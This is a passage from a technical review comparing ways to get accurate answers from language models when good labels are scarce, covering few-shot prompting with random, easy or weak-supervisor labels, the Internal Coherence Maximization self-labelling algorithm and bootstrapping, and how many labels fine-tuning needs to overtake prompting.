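On a fourth task, guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing, few-shot prompting with random labels did significantly worse than zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting already scored about 75%, against roughly 78% for a long prompt with gold labels. This fits the inference formula, because the plain question was enough to make the task clear and examples with random labels could only make it less clear.

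### Correct labels on easier questions

A supervisor who cannot label hard questions reliably might still label easy ones perfectly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether correctly labelled easy questions improve a model's answers to hard ones. They gave open models of up to 70 billion weights the easy questions as examples in a prompt, as training data for a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input), or as fine-tuning data. Difficulty ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Easy labels usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement over the untrained model that labels on hard questions would have given. The researchers also argued that easy data can be the better choice even for someone who cares only about hard questions, because hard data costs more and contains more mistakes.

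The finding makes sense if the labels mainly serve to identify the task. A few easy questions with correct answers are enough to show that the user wants correct answers. But easy examples cannot separate "true" from "what an educated person would believe", because the two give the same label on nearly every easy question. Which one the model applies to hard questions then depends on its prior.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to provoke that kind of failure. The methods they tested included zero-shot prompts, random few-shot prompts and an easy-to-hard method, which was a linear probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another. They did not try easy examples in a prompt, so the easy-to-hard results bear on prompting only indirectly. In one dataset, each statement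 came from a fact-checking website and had both a truth label and an unrelated political label. Every method did reasonably well when asked about political stance. When asked about factual accuracy, every method that had no gold labels from the dataset, except ensembles of one kind of probe, still tracked politics more closely than truth. Politics was the more salient feature, and neither a plain instruction nor correct labels on easy arithmetic was enough to make the methods track truth instead.

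Their easy-to-hard probe, trained only on those number comparisons, could also rank malicious computer commands above safe ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) using the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and only 0.67 with the 8-billion version. Easy labels transferred surprisingly far in the larger model, but their success depended on what was already salient in that model.

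Correctly labelled examples can also mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 32 sentiment examples to reverse their meaning, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. With all 32 rewritten, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, because the examples had made negation look like part of the rule.

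The scores of the largest models in the newer Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 families barely changed, and these models also had less to gain from examples of any kind. On the hardest logic problems in the same study, the 31-billion-weight Gemma-4 scored 87.3% with no examples and 85.9% with eight correct ones. Examples may have a similar effect on models that reason at length before answering. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes such models copying steps, and sometimes a conclusion, from a worked example that shared only some wording with the new problem.

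### Labels from a weak supervisor

A weak supervisor's labels are more accurate than random labels but less accurate than gold labels, so they should hurt performance little on tasks where random labels work almost as well as gold ones. On a task like Alpaca, they can't hurt performance unless they are wrong in a consistent direction. They should hurt more on a task like GSM8K, where the correctness of each label carries information, and most where the errors follow a rule that is plausible to the model.

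Random errors are mainly a problem in short prompts. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, wrong labels outnumber right ones in about 16% of five-example prompts. For a supervisor that is right 90% of the time, the figure is under 1%, which may partly explain why Burns and colleagues lost less accuracy with stronger supervisors. With 16 examples, the figure for the 70% supervisor falls below 3%. Consistent errors do not average out as examples are added.

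A supervisor that favors one label causes a different problem, even when most of its labels are right. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six base models of up to 8 billion weights eight examples with the same label, then tested them on items that needed the other label. Accuracy was 12% or lower for every model. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3 scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight examples had the same label, and 0% when all eight did. The models answered as if the labels in the prompt were the only ones allowed.

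If a supervisor approves 80% of the answers it sees, about a third of five-example prompts will by chance have the same label on every example. Choosing examples so that both labels appear equally often avoids this, and it can be done with the supervisor's labels, without any gold labels.

On open-ended tasks, the weak supervisor provides whole solutions, and a bad one demonstrates bad reasoning. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) prompted the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 with four randomly chosen, unchecked solutions from a weaker model. They print one problem in which John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15 instead of 25. The researchers also fine-tuned the strong model, but only on problems where its prompted answer agreed with the weak model's, since an open-ended answer that two models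 reach by different routes is more likely to be right.

Testing a single noisy example gives a rough early indication of whether noisy examples will help on a given task. Based on its experiments, *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) hypothesizes that the first example's effect predicts the effect of adding more. If one noisy example improves on zero-shot prompting, it is helping the model identify the task, and more should do no harm. If it lowers accuracy, the model could already identify the task, and more will lower accuracy further. This test requires a small set of gold labels, but far fewer than fine-tuning a weak supervisor does.

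## How far can a model get with no outside labels?

On a handful of benchmarks, a model fine-tuned on its own labels is as accurate as one fine-tuned on gold labels, provided the training set has only about 2,000 examples. Self-labelling is therefore the strongest label-free alternative to training on weak labels. Both methods produce a fine-tuned model, but self-labelling needs neither a supervisor nor the gold labels used to train one.

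The simplest way to self-label is to prompt a model zero-shot and use its answers as labels. This works badly for base models. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 base models given plain prompts scored 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA, close to guessing. A self-labelling method has to turn such answers into a much more accurate training set.

### Scoring a whole set of labels

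Wen and colleagues called their method Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model, and the main part of its score is mutual predictability:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples labelled so far, $x_i$ is one of them, $y_i$ is its current label, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the base model assigns. Each example is used once as the test case of a few-shot prompt, with all the others as demonstrations. The sum is close to zero when the model can predict each label from the others, and very negative when many labels are improbable. A high score means that the labels follow some rule the model recognizes.

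That rule could be "always answer True", so another term counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

The function $c$ is 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The rules behind it are simple. Two solutions to one mathematics problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and reply A can't be better than reply B while B is better than A. The full score is

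$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 50.

Wen and colleagues explain the score with four statements. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other two are that hacking unit tests (automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The four statements can be labeled true or false in sixteen ways, and the table scores four of these labelings with invented probabilities.

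| Labels, in the order above | Contradictions counted | Probability of each label given the other three (invented) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0 | 0.95 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | 0.70 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0 | 0.40 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 4 | 0.97 | −10.1 |

The top row is the intended labelling. The second row reverses every label and is just as free of contradictions. It is less likely only because the statements contain the word "harmless", whose meaning the model learned in pretraining. The third row labels both honesty and test-hacking as harmless, which fits no rule the model has learned. A researcher replicating the work commented under Wen and colleagues' LessWrong post that the consistency rules and the concepts named for each dataset ("truthfulness", "helpfulness") seemed to be the larger factors in the method's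 success.

The labelling in the bottom row, where every label is True, scores slightly higher than the intended one. Three demonstrations marked True make a fourth True very probable, and with $\alpha$ at 50 the penalty for four contradictions is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing $U(D)$ alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm repairs them directly. Without the consistency rules, their search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, but did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA.

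### The search

Trying every labelling of 2,000 examples is impossible, so the algorithm builds its set step by step.

1. It labels eight randomly chosen examples at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that share a consistency rule with something already labelled. It can also return to an old example, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
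3. It gives that example whichever label the model finds most probable, with the current set as the prompt.
4. It repairs any new contradictions by trying the consistent options for the two clashing labels and keeping the one with the highest $U(D)$.
5. It compares the new score with the old one. If the score rose, the change stays. If it fell by an amount $\Delta$, the change stays with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.

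The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard search method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls with each step. Suppose a new label lowers the summed log probability by 0.1, roughly the amount a label with a probability of 90% would lower it. With $\alpha$ at 50, the score drops by 5. The algorithm keeps such a label 61% of the time at the first step and about 6% of the time at the hundredth. A large $\alpha$ therefore makes the search reject many good labels, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when progress was slow. They based that choice on the speed of the search and did not check accuracy on any labelled data.

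Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between labelling no examples and labelling all of them. With no labels, the model has no context and does little better than guessing. When the team started by labelling every example, either at random or with zero-shot predictions, the search often got stuck. Even starting from eight wrong labels lowered final accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

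### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the finished labels. The accuracies below are averages with the spread the team reported.

| Task (training / test examples) | Model | Self-made labels | Comparison labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (2,560 / 2,971) | 8B | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 (gold) | 75.1 ± 0.7 |
| TruthfulQA (2,560 / 1,000) | 70B | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 (gold) | 81.9 ± 1.6 |
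| Alpaca (2,048 / 933) | 70B | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 (human) | 65.2 ± 0.5 |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, models trained on self-made labels scored within about a point of models trained on gold labels. On both tasks, they closed about 96% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and training on gold labels.

Alpaca is the closest of the three to weak supervision because one human annotator labeled each training example, while the test labels were a majority vote of four people. The model did 2.5 points better with its own labels than with these weak training labels. Labels from GPT-4o did no better than those from the single annotators.

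The TruthfulQA result is less trustworthy than the others because its consistency rule can settle answers the model was unsure of. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues described the rule as forbidding two different answers to one question from both being correct. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule actually uses the gold labels to group answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg among the wrong answers. The rule forces all four to be True or all four False. Since the four answers contradict one another, the model assigns a low probability to all four being True, and the search can reach the right labels without any knowledge of the cities. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't leak labels this way, because they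 follow from the answers themselves.

The method also worked on moral questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), ran it on four base models of 7 to 70 billion weights. On 2,024 everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, its labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on those labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. They also used the ethics collection from which Burns and colleagues took three of their prompting tasks. On its questions about excuses and fairness, accuracy rose from about 58% zero-shot to 80% for the 8-billion-weight Llama, and from just under 80% to 94% for the 70-billion version. Accuracy improved much less on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, from 52% to 60% for the smaller model.

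At a larger scale, the researchers at Anthropic used a variant that replaces the long prompts with fine-tuning. This method splits the data into parts, trains a model on all parts but one and uses it to relabel the part left out. They trained a reward model on such labels and then a chat assistant on that reward model. In one run, another Anthropic reward model preferred this assistant to one built with human labels in 60% of comparisons. In another, the two were level on average. The assistant without human labels was ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code, where the team suspected the human labels were better.

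### A task on which people are the weak supervisor

In one experiment, Wen and colleagues used people as the weak supervisors. Each item is a pair of blog posts, one written by a man and one by a woman, and the task is to pick the man's. Language models are much better at this than people. Five annotators, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, labelled 48 prompt examples and 100 test examples. They were right on 53.8% of the prompt examples and 60% of the test examples.

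The algorithm reached 79.7% with no labels, against 80.5% with gold labels. Prompting with the human labels did much worse than both. This is unsurprising, because the human labels are right 53.8% of the time, which is nearly random, and random labels in the prompt do worse on this task than no examples at all.

The experiment is weaker evidence for self-labelling than it first appears. Wen and colleagues put zero-shot accuracy at about 65%, which left about 15 points for the algorithm to gain. In Shrivastava and colleagues' rerun, asking the model a plain question already gave about 75%, perhaps partly because of a different prompt format. That is 15 points above the human annotators, and self-labelling adds only about three more. The case for ignoring a weak human supervisor is still strong, but it can be made with prompting alone.

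### Equally accurate labels can differ in value

Wen and colleagues tested whether pretrained models tolerate noise so well that any labels of roughly the right accuracy would have matched gold ones. They made label sets as accurate as the algorithm's but with errors placed at random, and put both kinds into long prompts for the Llama models. The algorithm's labels always gave substantially better results.

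Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran a stricter version that tested predictions of particular groups' views. They used the algorithm to label survey questions and other items as a member of a group, such as a Nigerian or a Republican, would answer them, then put the labels in a chat model's prompt. For the control, they randomly changed labels until the set fitted together less well but its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original, and they averaged the results over five such sets. The control did about eight points worse on two survey datasets, and the gap was smaller on two other tasks. On one of the surveys, the control did no better than a zero-shot prompt.

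The Bayesian account of prompting offers an explanation. Take ten examples, eight of them clear to the model and two unclear, and suppose that truth is the intended concept. The model expects a true label on a clear example 90% of the time. On the unclear ones it leans slightly the wrong way and gives the false label a 60% chance. In the first set, both errors fall on the unclear examples. Compared with the hypothesis that the labels are coin flips, this set favours truth by

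$$1.8^8 \times 1.2^2 \approx 159 \text{ to } 1$$

because each factor is the probability of a label under the truth concept divided by one half. In the other set, both errors fall on clear examples and the unclear ones are labelled correctly, which gives

$$1.8^6 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.87 \text{ to } 1$$

Both sets are 80% accurate (and the numbers are invented), but only the first tells the model what the task is.

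The accuracy of a set of labels is therefore a poor guide to its value. An error on an example that the model would get wrong anyway does little harm, while an error on an obvious case makes the task less clear. A weak supervisor's labels probably fall somewhere between self-made and randomly corrupted ones. A smaller model trained on similar text should get many of the same questions wrong, but it will also miss some that are easy for the strong student. If so, a weak supervisor's labels need to be noticeably more accurate than the student's own to be equally useful in a prompt. Both teams ran this test with prompts only, and random errors may do less harm in fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

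Self-made labels are useful because their errors match the model's own, but for the same reason they can't correct the model where it misinterprets the task. A weak supervisor that makes different errors can sometimes correct those mistakes.

### Cheaper ways to self-label

Two simpler methods drop the search and feed a model's answers back into its own prompt. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* starts with a few demonstrations with random labels. The model labels a pool of unlabelled examples, and its most confident predictions, spread evenly over the possible labels, become the demonstrations for the next round. On reasoning tasks, the model writes ten solutions to each problem. Its prediction is the most common final answer, and its confidence is the share of solutions that reach that answer.

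The method recovers from starting prompts that seriously hurt performance. In this GSM8K experiment, the model solved the problems itself, and the starting demonstrations contained scrambled reasoning.

| Prompt | Accuracy of Llama 3 70B | Accuracy of Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 73.7 | 61.0 |
| Scrambled examples | 30.3 | 19.3 |
| Self-labelled examples, round 1 | 60.7 | 56.7 |
| Self-labelled examples, round 2 | 76.7 | 71.2 |
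| Self-labelled examples, round 3 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| Self-labelled examples, round 4 | 80.7 | 69.8 |
| Gold examples | 82.3 | 67.9 |

On 17 ordinary classification tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an average zero-shot score of 40.7 on macro-F1, which weights every class equally. With eight examples in the prompt, it averaged 50.3 with random labels, 56.6 with gold labels and 63.2 with its own labels. Self-labelled examples beat gold ones partly because of how the researchers chose them. The gold examples were drawn at random from the training set, while the self-labelled ones were those the model was most confident about, which may make them better demonstrations. With 16 examples, self-labelling was only slightly ahead, at 61.4 against 61.1 for gold labels.

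Accuracy levelled off after about four rounds, and the labels in the prompt sometimes got worse even as the model's confidence rose. The method failed when the initial demonstrations had nothing to do with the questions. In that case, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 3.9% to 2.8% over four rounds.

Some later training methods for reasoning models make the same assumption, that the answer most attempts agree on is probably right. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) compares its own method with six others of this kind. One uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for matching the majority answer, and another lowers that reward where the majority looks unreliable.

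Bootstrapped few-shot prompting is even simpler. In the version Shrivastava and colleagues tested, the model first labels a random subset of the training data zero-shot. Each prompt for labeling a new subset then includes eight of these predictions, half True and half False. The final prompt includes 128 of the new predictions. For fine-tuning, the last round uses 32 examples. The model trains on 512 of the resulting labels, then labels the next 512. Extra rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points.

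Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of Wen and colleagues' algorithm account for its performance. They built methods that used random starting examples, the consistency rules, feeding predictions back, and starting with confident predictions, but left out the mutual predictability score.

| Where the labels come from | Share of the gap closed by prompting | Share of the gap closed by fine-tuning |
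|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping plus consistency rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

For prompting, the gap is the difference between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with a long prompt containing gold labels. For fine-tuning, it is the difference between the model's accuracy before fine-tuning and its accuracy after fine-tuning on gold labels. The range is across datasets.

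Labels that carry no information closed more than half of the gap between a zero-shot prompt and a model trained on gold labels on every dataset, and nearly all of it on some. Much of the gap on these benchmarks therefore comes from the zero-shot prompt being a poor way to ask. Feeding predictions back and enforcing consistency closed most of the rest. Selecting the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after that. On Alpaca and GSM8K, making zero-shot predictions consistent and fine-tuning on them was almost enough.

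Consistency rules need several candidate answers to the same question, so they can't help a user who has only one answer to check. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore applied the rules only when labelling the training set. Within those limits, methods that use no outside labels almost match gold labels on small training sets, but gold labels give better results on much larger ones.

### Reproducing the original algorithm

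Shrivastava and colleagues could not get the full algorithm to work reliably, even with the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the batch of 256 examples was complete. On author gender, it peaked near 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given much better results, but someone with no gold labels can't tell where the peak is. Other researchers told them of similar trouble.

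Alizadeh and colleagues had more success, as did Mahbub and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Shi Feng, with the original. They ran the search from several random starts and kept the labelling with the highest score. That selection needs no gold labels and may have protected them from runs that collapsed. In their tests with Llama 3.1 70B, prompts with the algorithm's labels scored 71.7% and 81.9% on the two surveys, against 71.2% and 81.0% with gold labels.

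The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Each time the algorithm considers a label, it must recompute the probability of every label in the set. Labelling $n$ examples therefore takes at least about $n^2/2$ runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples. A search over 2,560 examples would need more than three million. With the 70-billion-weight Llama on four high-end graphics processors, Shrivastava and colleagues took hours to label 256 examples. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes, because its computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples. For this reason, Canavan and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, used bootstrapping instead of the search in their later tests.

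### Where the information comes from

A method with no labels can't create information about the right answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that its accuracy comes from pretraining instead. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the joint probability the model gives them, predicting the first answer alone, the second given the first, and so on. Bootstrapping approximately maximizes this quantity. Wen and colleagues use a similar score, but condition each label on all the others.

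The choice between joint probability and mutual predictability can matter. Suppose two linked questions have a correct pair of answers with a joint probability of 89% and a mistaken pair with a joint probability of 9%, and each answer in the mistaken pair makes the other 90% likely. In natural log units, the mistaken pair scores 2.3 lower than the correct pair on joint probability but only 0.2 lower on mutual predictability, which measures how likely each answer is given the other and ignores how unlikely the pair is overall.

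Qiu and colleagues also studied methods that use a few true labels to choose among labellings, preferring those that are probable under some prior. They proved that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is closest to the process that produced the true labels. In practice, the closest prior available is a pretrained model. This explains why the approach can work, and it also implies that it will fail wherever pretraining represents the task poorly. For example, Wen and colleagues' algorithm did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun.

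The experimenters also supply information. They write the task description, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge their algorithm still needs. They also choose the data, and most benchmarks have roughly as many true items as false ones, which suits a method that puts equal numbers of each in its prompts. Canavan and colleagues removed such advantages and tested bootstrapping alongside other label-free methods. When they added a character to GSM8K prompts who agreed with one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 points. When 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no label-free method scored above 0.75 AUROC at telling safe commands from malicious ones. When they mixed political opinions in with the mathematics, the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the mathematics.

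Mahbub and colleagues ran into the limits of pretraining in two cases. The smallest of their six models, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, did worse with its self-made labels than with no examples on three of the four datasets. Even with the 70-billion-weight Llama, the algorithm's accuracy was near 50% at predicting Nigerian survey answers, possibly because little of the pretraining text reflects Nigerian opinion. The researchers then gave the algorithm the real survey answers to the four questions where the model was least certain and let it fill in the rest. Accuracy rose to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random.

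## How many labels does fine-tuning need to overtake prompting?

Mallen and Belrose ran the most direct test of this question in 2024, using a model with 8 billion weights and a very weak supervisor. Fine-tuning on weak labels matched a few-shot prompt at roughly 150 labels and was 12 points ahead by 650. The number of labels needed to match prompting depends heavily on the model, the task and the prompt. In experiments with gold labels, it has ranged from a few dozen to about 5,000.

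### Putting a price on labels

Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a fixed labelling budget between a few good labels and many poor ones. A gold label cost one unit and, in their main experiment, a weak label cost a tenth of a unit. They used Qwen-1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama-3 8B as the strong student. The budget also had to cover the examples held back to decide when to stop training.

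Their main method trains the student on weak labels and then on gold labels for different examples. With 100 units, for instance, they could buy 1,000 weak labels, 100 gold labels, or 500 weak and 50 gold. They varied this mix on five tasks and found three regimes:

- **Up to 64 units**, it was best to buy only weak labels, because so few gold labels could not train the student properly.
- **From 256 to 512 units**, a mixture was best. The weak labels brought the student close to the highest accuracy they could produce, and further gold labels then added more than further weak ones.
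- **From 1,024 units**, gold labels alone were best.

When a larger supervisor, Qwen-1.5 4B, supplied the weak labels, they worked better by themselves and mixing helped less.

The table below compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting on three of the tasks: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene), Social IQa and CosmosQA. Each accuracy is the method's best average at that budget or a smaller one, with the standard deviation over three runs. The label counts are calculated from the prices and the reported share of weak labels. That share is rounded, so the mixed counts are approximate.

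| Budget (units) | Labels used in plain fine-tuning | Few-shot prompt, weak labels | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with two weak examples in each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 58 ± 5 | – | – |
| 17 | up to 170 weak | 58 ± 5 | 60 ± 3 | 63 ± 7 |
| 65 | up to 650 weak | 58 ± 5 | 70 ± 2 | 75 ± 2 |
| 257 | about 1,200 weak and 140 gold | 58 ± 5 | 77 ± 2 | 77 ± 3 |
| 1,025 | about 420 weak and 980 gold | 58 ± 5 | 82 ± 2 | 84 ± 1 |
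| 4,097 | up to 4,097 gold | 58 ± 5 | 87 ± 1 | 88 ± 1 |

### Where the two methods cross

With up to 170 weak labels, fine-tuning scored 60% and the prompt 58%, a tie given the spread between runs. With up to 650, fine-tuning scored 70%, clearly beating the prompt. In a version of the same experiment where weak labels cost half a unit each, 65 units bought about 120 labels, a tenth of them gold, and fine-tuning scored only 56%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to catch up with prompting somewhere between 120 and 170 labels, though the range could be wider given the noise.

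Below that point, prompting makes much better use of its labels than fine-tuning does. At the higher price, prompts with at most 10 weak labels averaged 52%, and prompts with at most 34 reached the full 58%. Fine-tuning on 17 gold labels gave 50%, which is no better than guessing. This is partly because fine-tuning has to train the student's new output layer from scratch, while a prompted model answers with tokens it was already trained to predict.

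The prompt's score is the same at every budget because the table reports the best result so far, and no larger prompt beat the one with at most 34 labels. The constant score doesn't show how much a longer prompt could have helped, because few-shot prompting runs into memory and context-length limits on large datasets, as Mallen and Belrose note. The crossing point also depends on how good the prompt is. If a better one had scored 70%, fine-tuning would have needed about 650 weak labels to match it.

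The budgets also leave out the 8,000 gold labels that trained the supervisor, nearly twice as many as the largest budget could buy. Someone who already has a supervisor can ignore them, but someone who would have to train one could instead use gold labels directly. With 4,097 gold labels, the student reached 87%, far more than it ever did with weak labels alone. When weak labels cost a hundredth of a unit, the student reached 75% with up to 6,500 of them and the confidence loss, only 6 points more than with 650.

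After training the student on weak labels, Mallen and Belrose also tried collecting gold labels only for the examples where its probability was closest to 50%. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 units and made no difference at the other budgets. The method also requires someone to label examples between two rounds of training.

### Why wrong labels cost more in training than in a prompt

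The last column of the table shows results for a hybrid method. Each training input starts with two weakly labelled examples, followed by the question for the student to answer. At 65 units this raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, the largest reliable gain. At larger budgets it added at most two points. Mallen and Belrose suggested that the examples make the task more salient to the model, so it has less to learn in training.

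They then varied the quality of the labels in each place separately. Replacing weak labels with gold ones inside the prompt made little difference, while replacing them in the training targets made a large one. The training objective shows why the two places differ:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum \log P_\theta(y_* \mid C, x_*)$$

Here $x_*$ is the question, $y_*$ its training label, $C$ the set of examples placed before the question, and $\theta$ the model's weights. If $y_*$ is wrong, training changes $\theta$ to make the wrong answer more likely. A wrong label in $C$ only changes the input. The examples still show the topic and format, and training can teach the model to rely little on their labels.

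This finding applies to fine-tuning and is weaker evidence about prompting alone. In the earlier GSM8K comparison, using gold labels instead of random ones in an ordinary prompt added about 7 points.

### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned three models on MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects, to see how the number of labels needed changes with scale. The weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and were 70.2% accurate.

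| Student | Effect of fine-tuning on gold labels |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 256 or 1,024 labels did not reliably bring out its knowledge |
| Llama-3 70B | 256 or 1,024 labels brought out most of its knowledge |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 labels, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, gave 92% accuracy |

In experiments with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial chat model, weak labels were not worth buying at any budget tested, because ten gold labels were already enough.

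They called the scaling trend weak evidence and listed several confounders. GPT-4o-mini may be a larger model, but OpenAI's service may also include optimizations that they could not see. OpenAI had also trained the model further after pretraining, which may make MMLU questions especially easy for it. And because the service did not allow a new output layer, they read GPT-4o-mini's answer from its existing scores for "Yes" and "No", whereas the Llama models had to learn a new layer. The comparison between the two Llama models avoids these problems and shows the same trend, though it covers only one step in size.

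The experiment did not include a prompted baseline on MMLU. If ten labels are enough to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini to 92%, a prompt with ten examples might well have come close, and fine-tuning might have needed many more labels to overtake prompting, if it did at all.

### From 2,000 examples to 30,000

All the budgets so far are small by the standards of ordinary fine-tuning. The self-labelling results in the previous section used about 2,000 training examples, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many available. Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000.

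Fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points. The methods without outside labels, including bootstrapped few-shot prompting, improved by less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

The collapse probably comes from labelling in batches. The model trains on each batch before it labels the next, so a bias from one batch can affect the labels in the next. Labelling all the data once, before any training, prevented the collapse but did not produce the missing gains. For bootstrapping and for random few-shot labels made consistent, 30,000 fixed labels were no better than 2,000. For zero-shot labels made consistent, fixed labels were also significantly worse on the small training sets.

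In a later paper, Canavan and colleagues limit the finding that self-made and gold labels work about equally well to small training sets. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the larger runs teach the model something new. They did not test the full search algorithm at the larger size because it would have required an enormous amount of computation.

They did not try labels from a weak supervisor either, but the Alpaca result suggests how such labels might perform. In the smaller Alpaca set, a single human annotator labelled each training example, and some of those labels are wrong. If the rest of the data was labelled the same way, the 10-point gain on Alpaca came from a large number of imperfect outside labels, which is close to weak supervision. However, human labels with independent errors may be more useful than a small model's labels, because a small model tends to get the same kinds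 of question wrong each time.

### Crossing points with gold labels

Several newer studies compare prompting with fine-tuning on correct labels. They can't show how fine-tuning on weak labels would compare, but they help explain why the number of labels fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting varies.

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested Google's public Gemma-2 models on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. For prompting, they reported the best result among prompts containing 1 to 100 examples.

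| Model | Gold examples available | Few-shot prompt | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 30 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30 | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2 2B | about 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | about 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | about 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

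At every model size, plain fine-tuning was less accurate than prompting when both used 30 examples, but more accurate when both used 150. Prompting accuracy barely changed between 30 and 150 examples. The prompts contained only examples and no instructions, which may have lowered their accuracy. On 11 more ordinary language tasks, with at most 100 examples each, prompting and plain fine-tuning performed equally well for the two larger models.

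*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compares ways to score how strongly a text expresses a quality, such as fear of immigration or grandstanding. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs of texts did almost as well as a model nine times its size with its best prompt. For grandstanding, DeBERTa, a much smaller and older type of model, beat the best prompt on one measure after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, but it needed more data to match the prompt on another.

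Fine-tuning needed many more labels to overtake prompting in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), which used a set of mathematics problems. A prompt with three examples matched fine-tuning on 5,000. Pretrained models have already seen a lot of mathematics, so a few examples may have been enough to show them what kind of answer to write, and fine-tuning may have had to make them better at mathematics to outperform prompting.

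In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of pretraining by inventing languages, each a set of rules for building strings of symbols. They gave 18 public models up to 1,024 strings, either in a prompt or as training data, and checked whether the models assigned higher probability to correct strings than to slightly corrupted ones. Fine-tuning did better for most models when the test strings came from the language they had learned, and the two methods did equally well on different languages. Larger models did better with prompts but not with fine-tuning, which agrees with the trend Burns and colleagues found on ordinary tasks.

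### Why prompting stops improving

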